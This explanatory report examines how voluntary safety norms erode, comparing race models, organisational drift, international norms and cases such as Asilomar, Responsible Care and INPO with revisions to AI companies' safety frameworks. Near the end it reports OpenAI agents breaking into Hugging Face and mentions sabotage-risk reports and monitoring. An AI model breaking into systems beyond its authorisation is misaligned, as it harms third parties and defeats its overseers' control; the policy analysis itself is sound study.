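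Damage to its reputation could reduce what a company gains by dropping the norm alone, if outsiders can tell who dropped it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that under voluntary commitments, AI companies themselves define safety, judge whether they have met their own standards and interpret the results. Companies also share a reputation to some extent, so one company's accident can hurt a careful rival. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests that compulsory insurance could raise the industry's profits as well as public welfare by preventing an AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident.

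A team with a large lead has the best chance of resisting the pressure. Suppose every team in Armstrong's model knows all the capabilities, and the leader is ahead by D and chooses a safety level of s. The runner-up can overtake by choosing a safety level of s − D, which is also its expected payoff. If it stays behind, it gets s × (1 − e), where e is the level of enmity between teams. Overtaking stops being worthwhile once D is at least s × e, so the leader can choose a safety level as high as D/e without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. At maximum enmity, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of only 0.3. If enmity is 0.3, the same lead allows complete safety.

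Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that can either pause or race with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, and find a similar pattern: the pressure to race is greatest when the states are nearly level. Unlike in Armstrong and colleagues' model, the harm from a catastrophe can exceed the benefit of a safe win, and if both states think the harm would be great enough, both pause out of self-interest. Between these extremes, under some conditions each state will pause only if it trusts the other to, as in the two-company game with the penalty. Under others, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races because it sees a chance to catch up. A state that pauses because it is ahead may therefore lose its lead.

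### Drift without a decision

So far companies have dropped norms on purpose, but organisations can also wear a norm down without anyone deciding to. The safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described how this happens in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). Staff constantly try small variations in how they work. Managers push them towards cheaper methods, and staff prefer methods that take less effort, so over time the variations move towards the edge of what is safe.

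Layers of protection can hide this movement. If staff skip one check while others remain, usually nothing happens, so they conclude that skipping it is harmless. People in another department may be skipping a different check for the same reason. Rasmussen's main example is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. Different parts of the company handled passenger numbers, schedules and docking procedures separately, each trying to save time or money, and none could see the combined effect.

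Rasmussen thought safety campaigns could counter this pressure, but only while they continued. A wider safety margin may not help much either, because people tend to adapt and use it up. He preferred to make the edge of safe operation visible and let people practise working near it. Capability thresholds in AI safety frameworks are an attempt to mark such an edge, though AI developers have much less experience of where theirs lies than ferry operators do.

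In *System Effects*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied a similar slide at NASA, which lost the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. On flights before the Challenger accident, hot gas had damaged the O-rings, the rubber seals in the booster rockets. Foam had been breaking off and hitting shuttles for years before a piece fatally damaged Columbia. Each time a shuttle came back safely, engineers had more reason to think they understood the problem. According to Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, NASA waived the O-ring requirements instead of stopping flights to redesign the joint. Vaughan calls this process the normalisation of deviance, in which people come to treat a departure from the rules as normal because nothing bad has followed.

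NASA stopped flights for obvious dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct, but let ambiguous problems through because the schedule left no time to study them fully. Much of the evidence about dangerous AI capabilities is similarly ambiguous, including the results of Anthropic's biology trial. A company that releases a model after an unclear result and sees no harm may find the next unclear result easier to accept.

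Top administrators and safety staff knew about both faults but relied on the project engineers to tell them how serious the faults were. After Challenger, a presidential commission recommended a safety office with independent funding and direct authority over safety work throughout the agency. NASA created the office, but each space centre kept its own safety staff, still funded by the programmes they were checking. Later budget decisions by the White House and Congress undid some of the other reforms.

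Rasmussen and Vaughan both worked backwards from accidents, which makes drift look more inevitable than it may be, because organisations that noticed drift and stopped it in time had no accident to investigate.

### How norms between states weaken

Researchers in international relations have studied norms whose outcomes were less clear-cut, such as bans on torture and on the use of mercenaries. Like early AI norms, these often have no higher authority to enforce them. Researchers disagree on what counts as decline. *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025) explains that some judge it by a norm's legal standing, others by compliance or by how widely states accept the norm, and that they often reach competing conclusions.

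In 2012, Diana Panke and Ulrich Petersohn argued that the norm against mercenaries was dead. They thought norms unravel when states break them and nobody punishes the violation. Percy and Sandholtz disagreed in *Why norms rarely die* (2022), arguing that norms can survive even widespread violation and that what looks like death is usually modification, replacement or obsolescence. Petersohn, in *The Anti-mercenary norm and the Market for Combat Force*, later described a market in combat services that has grown since 2013 although the norm still bans them. He argues that once someone has broken the norm, all the parties have an interest in keeping up an appearance of compliance.

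Precise norms may be more fragile than vague ones. Panke and Petersohn (2016), in *Norm challenges and norm death*, examined six cases and concluded that when challengers are stronger than defenders, a precise norm dies if the context is changing, because nobody can reinterpret it to fit, while a vague norm in a stable context survives with a narrower scope. If this carries over to AI, where the context changes constantly, an exact promise to pause is more vulnerable than a general expectation that developers test their models. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, which dropped the pause commitment and kept the framework, fits that pattern. But a vague norm may survive because it requires little of developers.

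Open dispute can strengthen a norm. *Things We Lost in the Fire* (Deitelhoff and Zimmermann, 2013) distinguishes arguments about how a norm applies from arguments about whether it is right. Its example of the first kind concerns the responsibility to protect, under which states must protect their people from atrocities and other countries should step in if they fail. In 2008, after a cyclone struck Myanmar and its military government refused foreign aid, France's foreign minister said the norm applied. The debate that followed clarified the norm by establishing that it generally did not cover natural disasters, and did not cast doubt on the duty itself.

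The ban on commercial whaling, by contrast, weakened. Countries agreed on it in 1982, and commercial whaling had stopped by the end of the decade. At first they argued about exceptions, such as Japan's whaling for scientific research. During the 1990s, Norway, Iceland and Japan increasingly questioned whether there should be a ban at all, especially once scientists had declared some whale populations not endangered. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann attribute this shift to aggressive campaigning, threats of American sanctions and the lack of any body that could settle disputes. Even so, whaling had not risen dramatically when they wrote.

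Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from six cases in *International Norm Disputes* (2023). Norms tended to weaken when challengers attacked their core claims, and to stay robust when people argued only about how to apply them and the argument did not become permanent. In the four modern cases, challengers began attacking the norm itself because they believed the institutions in charge were unfair. In the two historical cases, privateering and the transatlantic slave trade, the challengers' relative power mattered instead.

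In AI, people can dispute how a norm applies, such as whether a particular model has crossed a capability threshold, or they can dispute the norm itself, such as whether any company should pause when its rivals won't. Under a voluntary framework, the company usually decides on its own how the norm applies. Rivals and critics who distrust its decision have no neutral body to appeal to, the same gap that Deitelhoff and Zimmermann found in the whaling dispute.

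## What became of early safety norms in other fields?

Four older norms have faced similar pressures for decades. Biologists paused some genetic experiments in 1974, nuclear operators responded to a 1979 accident by setting up a body to inspect one another's plants, American chemical companies adopted a code of conduct in 1989, and computer security researchers gradually settled on warning software makers before publishing a flaw. No statute created any of these norms, and they turned out very differently.

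### The pause on recombinant DNA

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. According to Russo's *Reconsidering Asilomar*, the technique appeared in 1973, and a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg soon called for an international moratorium. Their letter of July 1974 asked colleagues to hold off on giving bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and on putting DNA from tumour viruses into bacteria. The group feared that the bacteria might escape and spread, because they were related to bacteria that live in the human gut. Researchers appear to have kept to the pause, although nobody could enforce it.

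The moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted until February 1975, when scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) reported in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that the scientists had agreed most of the work could go ahead behind physical and biological barriers that matched the estimated risk. A biological barrier might be a strain of bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments still had to wait, including those with DNA from highly dangerous microbes. Berg and colleagues also wrote that protection should be strictest at the beginning and change as methods improved and estimates of the risk changed.

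The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the country's biological research, turned these principles into guidelines in 1976. Laboratories that broke them could lose their grants. In 1980 Martin Cline, of the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients abroad without his university's approval, and the NIH took away some of his funding. The guidelines did not bind private companies, though many followed them. Congress considered bills that would have covered everyone and passed none.

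Meanwhile, researchers tested the danger. Volunteers swallowed the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, and it did not colonise their guts. NIH scientists put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and found that the bacteria were far less infectious to mice than the virus. The NIH began loosening the guidelines at the end of 1978 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s. Nobody has documented any harm to public health from this research. That might be partly because of the precautions, but the looser rules have been in force much longer than the strict ones were.

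### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990, and polls found that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. The industry's main US trade association made a programme called Responsible Care a condition of membership in 1989. Members promised to keep improving their health, safety and environmental performance, and accepted more than 100 management practices.

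The practices specified what companies had to set up, without requiring particular results. A member had to reduce waste, for instance, but could choose how much, and could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the code, but a decade later it had not expelled anyone for doing so.

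In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox compared members with non-members, using the emissions that 3,606 plants from about 1,500 firms had to report to the federal government between 1987 and 1996. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business, and scored the plant by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

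Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. In direct comparisons, members improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, but this check could rely only on firms that joined or left during the period. They found no sign in any of their analyses that membership sped up improvement.

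The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the same years. Non-members reduced their emissions faster after 1990 than before, while members continued at roughly their earlier pace. Without this comparison, readers could easily have credited Responsible Care with the industry's decline. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn outsiders' attention to the companies that had not joined.

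Estimates for 1988 to 2001 imply that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent but prevented between 0.7 and 3 accidents a year per 100 plants, depending on the method. Members may have focused on the part of the code that dealt with accidents because a company pays for much of the damage when its own plant explodes, while its neighbours bear most of the harm from routine emissions.

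The association made outside certification compulsory from 2005. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* (Tuck School of Business), King writes that more successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance, but the change seems to have made little difference here. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) studied 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. A likely reason is that an auditor who checks for the required management practices can pass a plant whose emissions have not changed.

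Responsible Care is still running. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports nearly 1,200 member facilities under third-party audit and a 6 percent fall in hazardous air pollutants since 2017, but it doesn't compare members with non-members. The norm's text has survived and companies still follow its procedures, but the evidence that it reduces pollution is poor.

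### Nuclear operators inspecting each other

The core of a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, partly melted in March 1979. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, and in December nuclear plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). They promised to exceed the legal minimum and to let people from other companies judge whether they had.

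The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 2010 as a possible model for oil companies. INPO sent a team of about 20 people to inspect each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. Roughly a third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were employees of other operators who joined for that one inspection. They spent two weeks preparing, two weeks at the site, and one or two more reviewing their findings.

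INPO then graded the plant from 1 to 5. Once a year, INPO's president met privately with the chief executives of all 26 operators and revealed every grade. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain it at the meeting.

INPO has no legal authority (GAO, *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations*, 1991), but others can penalize companies that ignore it. The operators' mutual insurer charges less for plants with top INPO grades. It also requires owners to stay in INPO or arrange equivalent oversight, and no owner had left by 2010. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, can shut a plant down. In the two-company game above, such penalties would apply to any company that drops the norm, whatever its rivals do.

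INPO established its power at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. From 1984 its inspectors reported serious problems there, including workers asleep on the job. The owner's response did not satisfy them, and their concerns prompted the NRC to order a shutdown. When the owner proposed a plan to restart, an industry panel convened by INPO condemned it so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs.

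US nuclear plants have since become safer by several measures. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer, and the industry cut its collective radiation accident rate to a sixth of its 1980s level. These results are better than Responsible Care's, but it is harder to tell what caused them. Every operator belonged to INPO, so nobody can compare members with non-members, and the NRC was inspecting the same plants throughout.

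The system also reduced what the public could learn. INPO keeps its reports confidential, and its officials told GAO that publicity would make operators defensive and less candid. GAO found about 12 occasions in two years when NRC staff decided not to issue a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. In 1982 the NRC also cut one kind of special inspection from ten plants a year to between three and six, because INPO was doing something similar.

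### Warning software makers before publishing a flaw

In coordinated disclosure, a person who finds a security flaw in software tells the maker privately, allows time for a fix, and then publishes. In the 1990s many researchers published immediately because makers tended to ignore private reports. A deadline became the usual compromise. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University normally waits 45 days, and Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has generally allowed 90 days since 2014.

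A single researcher can enforce the deadline without anyone's permission, by publishing the flaw if the maker does nothing. Project Zero reported that makers took about 80 days on average to fix the flaws it found in 2018 and 52 days in 2021, when only one missed its deadline. These figures cover one well-known team, and makers may respond more slowly to an unknown researcher.

Little besides reputation and money keeps researchers who find a software flaw to the norm of reporting it privately and waiting for a fix. A researcher who publishes without warning may lose colleagues' respect and the rewards that many companies pay for private reports. But researchers can also sell a flaw in secret. In 2019 one broker offered up to $2.5 million for a way to take over an Android phone. The norm therefore works best on people who want a public career in security. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted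 in 2024, requires manufacturers to have a disclosure policy but does not require independent researchers to wait before publishing.

The custom of reporting a software flaw, waiting and then publishing it has lasted through enormous changes in software, probably because it does not depend on any particular kind of software. People can also adjust the details. In 2021, for example, Project Zero began waiting 30 days after a timely fix before releasing technical details, so that users had time to install the fix.

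### Why the outcomes differed

| Norm | Main sanction | Outside inspection | Shared fate after one accident | Pace of technical change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Loss of public grants | Local committees and the NIH | Strong: fear of new laws | Fast |
| Responsible Care | Expulsion, unused in its first decade | None required until 2005 | Strong: one reputation for all | Slow |
| INPO | Higher premiums, loss of cover, shutdown | Peers, insurers and the NRC | Very strong | Slow |
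| Vulnerability disclosure | Publication for makers, lost standing for finders | Anyone with the software | Weak | Fast |

Chemical and nuclear companies had a reason to start self-regulation programmes because one company's failure could hurt its whole industry, but this can't explain why one programme did better than the other. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, notes that the industry as a whole often bears the costs when self-regulation fails, so individual companies are still tempted to free-ride. King and Lenox add that a trade association can protect a shared reputation by changing public perception instead of fixing the underlying problem.

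Sanctions are a more plausible explanation, though INPO also had fewer companies to watch and less competition between them. Offshore drilling helps test this, because many oil companies work under more than one regulator. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling found that between 2004 and 2009, the number of worker deaths per hour worked was more than four times as high in US waters as in European waters. In the United States, the industry's lobbying group wrote many of the safety standards that the government adopted, and one industry representative said those standards had sunk to the "lowest common denominator".

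Outside inspection seems to work only when a bad result has consequences. The chemical industry's Responsible Care program added auditors, and its measured results did not change. In the nuclear industry, a bad report from INPO could raise a company's insurance costs or help end an executive's career. Fast technical change did less damage to safety norms than one might expect, because both of the norms in fast-moving fields had an accepted way to revise their rules.

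### Less danger or less money?

A norm may weaken because people learn that the danger is smaller than they feared, or because they are no longer willing to accept the burdens it imposes. The norms for recombinant DNA research weakened mainly for the first reason. Scientists ran experiments that could have shown a serious danger, published the results, and then loosened the rules. Their strong interest in getting back to work is a reason to examine their evidence closely, but not to dismiss it.

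After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska in 1989, the oil industry promised significant funding for research on responding to spills. According to the national commission that investigated the 2010 blowout of BP's Macondo well, companies soon forgot those commitments as memories of the accident faded, though nobody had shown that large spills had become harmless. The industry was badly unprepared when the Macondo well blew out.

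Nuclear inspection is now harder to classify as a norm that persisted or eroded. The NRC voted for leaner oversight in March 2026. NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) reports a 38 percent total cut in baseline inspection hours, including earlier changes and proposed changes to security inspections. It cites 25 years of safe operation and improved performance, along with directions from Congress and the president. The safety record is evidence for the cut, but inspections may have contributed to that record, so it does not show how plants would perform with fewer of them. Before the vote, an NRC employee told CNN that inspectors had made significant safety findings that the plants had missed. NRC staff are due to assess the combined effect of the changes by December 2028 and then review the agency's agreement with INPO.

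### Where the comparison with AI fails

INPO inspected 104 reactors at fixed sites, built to a small number of known designs. Inspecting them every two years made sense, but a frontier developer can release several generations of models in that time. Nuclear operators also needed a federal licence, which the regulator could revoke, while AI developers have generally trained and released models without one. Even for offshore drilling, the commission expected that INPO would be hard to copy, because companies might refuse to reveal trade secrets to rivals and would want assurance that cooperating on safety did not break antitrust law. Frontier developers have the same worries, and they compete much more directly than electricity companies did.

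The biologists could learn about risk gradually because many laboratories worked with the same weakened bacteria, so a reassuring result in one was useful to the others. A new AI model may have abilities that the previous one lacked, so old test results are a poor reason to relax precautions. Most of the biologists also depended on public grants, whereas frontier AI developers raise money from investors and customers.

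Chemical emissions are also much easier to measure than the risk of an AI catastrophe. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because federal law required members and non-members to report their emissions in the same way, and they thought a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. An AI safety norm could fail just as badly without anyone being able to prove it.

Software makers can usually repair a flaw and send users the fix, but AI developers often can't remove a dangerous ability from a trained model as cleanly. If they have already released the weights, a 90-day warning wouldn't let them recall the copies people have downloaded.

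## How have AI companies changed their written safety promises?

Frontier developers often revise their safety frameworks, and some revisions have removed promises that would have been burdensome to keep. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has the longest record of revisions, which the company logs publicly.

### Nine versions of one policy

| Version | Effective date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
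| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Makes the pause commitment, with an exception for extreme emergencies |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Broadens the exception; replaces fixed testing rules with more general ones |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Adds a threshold for help to state weapons programmes; drops a promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Narrows the list of thieves that ASL-3 security must stop |
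| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Drops the pause commitment; adds industry-wide recommendations, Risk Reports and a Roadmap |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarifies the AI research threshold; confirms that the company may still pause if it chooses |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, request outside reviews |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revises the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons |
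| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Narrows the AI research threshold; limits who must receive fully unredacted Risk Reports |

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was building AI so recklessly that an imminent global catastrophe was likely, and AI would help to stop it. Under version 2.0, the rival no longer had to be a bad actor. The new exception, quoted by GovAI, applied if another developer "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, and would put significant effort into asking the US government to regulate. The exception was in a footnote, and many readers continued to think Anthropic had promised to pause whatever its rivals did.

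In version 2.0, Anthropic also removed a rule it had not managed to follow. It had originally promised a safety buffer, so that tests would give warning while models were still a sixfold scale-up away from a dangerous threshold. A year later, it disclosed that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish that buffer, because its methods could not confidently predict the effects of scaling. Version 2.0 uses informal estimates instead. This looks like a sensible correction, but it also means that outsiders cannot check whether the company has left a large enough safety margin.

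Version 2.2 changed only a footnote, but it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which is meant to stop people stealing a model's weights. The old footnote explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, while the new one excludes all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the biological threat came from large numbers of people getting unguarded access. It said they were more likely to get that access through a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, than through theft. Later that month, the company switched on ASL-3.

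### What changed in version 3.0

In version 2.2, Anthropic still described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 instead separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do, such as keeping ASL-3, from recommendations for the whole industry, such as security against theft by states. Anthropic does not promise to follow these recommendations on its own.

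Anthropic justified the change by arguing that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME that one-sided commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The company did keep a promise to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research:

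- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends if it loses its lead.
- **All its competitors are careful.** If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

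Neither promise applies if even one competitor is close behind with weak safeguards. But a written promise would be most useful in that situation, because a close rival gives the leader more reason to take risks, as in Armstrong and colleagues' race model.

Version 3.0 also removed a lower threshold, for models that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have had to write a detailed case that it had reduced to acceptable levels the risks from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend). On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. The rewrite also dropped nuclear and radiological weapons and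 references to cyberattacks, and added sabotage by AI systems as a category. GovAI found no explanation for the removals.

Anthropic added two kinds of document to make up for what it had removed. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers its public models and some it uses only internally, and explains why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the risks. If a report relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are already dangerous, the board and the Trust must both approve it. An outside review is compulsory only if the report covers a model that has crossed the AI research threshold and the public version leaves out so much that readers can't judge the overall risk. The company's leaders or the Trust decide whether the omissions are that serious. Since April, the Trust has also been able to request a review in other cases.

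Anthropic says the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap are ambitious but achievable, and are not hard commitments. One goal was to build an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run between April and September. The Roadmap also includes a plan for a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). GovAI objects that Anthropic both sets these goals and judges whether it has met them.

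### Anthropic reaches its threshold

Anthropic soon had to apply the new policy. The policy's AI research threshold is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and this is plausibly due in large part to AI doing the research.

A doubling means that one year brings as much progress as two ordinary years. In an example from Anthropic, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in an ordinary year, for a ninefold gain. A year of doubled progress would therefore need roughly an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

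In July 2026, version 3.4 ruled out meeting this threshold when AI only keeps progress from slowing. Progress must also be twice as fast as the fastest extended pace before AI contributed significantly. Suppose progress would have slowed to threefold a year without AI's help, but AI tools kept it at ninefold. AI would have doubled the pace, since two threefold years make a ninefold gain, but the threshold would not be met because progress had not sped up. Anthropic explained that it wanted to catch the point at which progress becomes self-reinforcing, and that a steady pace might not show this.

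The timing of this revision could look suspicious. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's August Risk Report. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts METR's calculation that the report's figures implied a speed-up of 1.97, just below the threshold of 2. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, a week after the revision, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

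On 10 November, however, Anthropic announced in an amended share prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, and still did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold. The announcement makes it less likely that the company changed the definition in July to avoid declaring that it had met the threshold. But outsiders can't properly assess the decision because Anthropic hasn't published enough of its forecasts.

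When the threshold is met, Anthropic must now do more safety work, but it does not have to stop development. It must pursue ambitious security research, keep and analyse logs of all critical AI development, test its models' alignment systematically and publish Risk Reports subject to outside review. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says people generally understood the old policy to require security against state-backed thieves if AI research became dramatically faster. He thought Anthropic could not plausibly achieve that in time without a pause or near-pause that could last years. The old commitment might therefore have started to apply less than nine months after the company dropped it. This is uncertain because the old thresholds applied to models, and the November decision rested partly on models that did not yet exist.

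Anthropic did later delay its next model, on 30 November, to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company could wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Cyberattacks are not one of the policy's capability thresholds, so the delay looks like a choice rather than the result of a written rule.

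The delay fits Amodei's stated position better than it fits the old pause commitment. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but argued that companies should slow down enough to develop it safely. Amodei added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, sceptical of how far the company will go alone, read its prospectus as saying that it would bring in outside evaluators by itself but would do the rest only if the whole industry did (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (ABC News, 2026) reported an outside group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before.

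### OpenAI's clause about rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI added an escape clause to the second version of its safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. According to The Decoder, OpenAI can do this only if overall risk does not rise.

That condition may restrain OpenAI less than it seems. Once a rival's model gives dangerous help to anyone who wants it, a second model that does the same may add little to the total risk. If several developers reason this way, each can lower its safeguards in response to the last one that did. By contrast, Anthropic's promise to make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguards can only raise standards, although it doesn't oblige the company to delay a release.

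OpenAI made other changes at the same time. According to Fortune, critics objected that it had turned mandatory tests of whether a model could spread disinformation and undermine democracy into a voluntary consideration. But OpenAI also promised to publish Safeguards Reports describing its protections and assessing how well they worked. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), described the revision as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most, with stronger requirements for reducing them.

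In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices meet new legal requirements in California and the EU. It kept its Preparedness Framework to cover its wider approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also has a separate document for its legal duties. Separating the documents makes it easier to see which promises are still voluntary.

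OpenAI later took precautions that went further than its own framework. In July 2026, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI also had early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's highest threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and by holding its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer. It also expanded its monitoring, which it estimated used extra computing power equal to roughly 20 percent of what the monitored models used. OpenAI concluded that it needed to go beyond its current framework, and promised to revise it.

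A company may therefore tighten its precautions before it updates its written framework. Relying on this is a problem because OpenAI acted after a serious incident, and one purpose of writing thresholds in advance was to make companies act before one.

### Smaller changes of wording

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' safety frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a paper for SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management. Their 65 criteria were based on practice in high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent (Cohere) to 34 percent (Anthropic), with a median of 18 percent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so most companies could have promised much more using existing practices.

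Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification. When a company publishes neither a log of its changes nor its reasons, outsiders can't easily tell whether it has learned something or lowered its standards. These scores measure companies' written promises, and a company could do more or less than it promised.

In its draft framework of February 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, described what it "would" do in response to an imminent threat, but the August version changed "would" to "may". A company that says only that it may shut down a dangerous system can leave it running and still comply. Stelling and colleagues credited xAI with describing its responses to incidents in some detail, but marked it down because every step was discretionary. Most of the twelve companies used similarly loose language for major decisions such as pausing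 development.

Google DeepMind expanded its framework between version 2.0 (February 2025) and version 3.0 (September 2025), adding a threshold for models that could manipulate people in seriously harmful ways and extending its safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. However, Stelling and colleagues noted that the company only "aims" to tell governments when a model reaches a critical threshold and poses a material risk to public safety, and does not promise to publish its test results.

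Meta's framework scored highest of the twelve for its plans to add newly discovered risks to its assessments. But that process starts only when a model can enable someone to carry out a threat scenario from beginning to end. Stelling and colleagues point out that this could miss a model whose harmful abilities fall short of that.

### The dispute over the pause commitment

Karnofsky pushed for Anthropic's rewrite for about a year and has defended it in a personal capacity. He worked with METR to develop the idea of such policies in 2023. He wanted them to get companies working urgently on safeguards, test practices that governments might later require, and build agreement about the risks. He says that bringing about a voluntary pause was never a core goal. The original proposal already let a careful developer continue in some circumstances if others rushed ahead.

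He regards the 2023 policy as a first draft, and would have proposed a far less ambitious one if he had known that people would treat it as almost sacred. But he accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause.

Karnofsky's main complaint is that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions, but he felt enormous pressure. He also doubts that a pause would have persuaded others to do the same. A company may be unable for a long time to show either that its model is safe or that it is dangerous. Anthropic had been in that position over biological weapons for nine months when it published version 3.0 of the policy.

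The November declaration gives his argument some support. Once the consequences were milder, Anthropic announced that it had met a major threshold, even though the evidence was close and it could have waited. But having an independent body decide whether a model had crossed a threshold could also relieve the pressure, without removing the consequences. Anthropic says that third parties would probably be the best judges of developers' safety arguments, but that no well-established organisations yet review Risk Reports in the way it has in mind. Independent judges would not have solved Anthropic's other problem, that rivals might carry on while it paused.

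Critics put more weight on trust. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on for important decisions. This objection holds even if the new policy is better. For instance, anyone who took a job at Anthropic because of the pause commitment relied on a promise that the company later withdrew.

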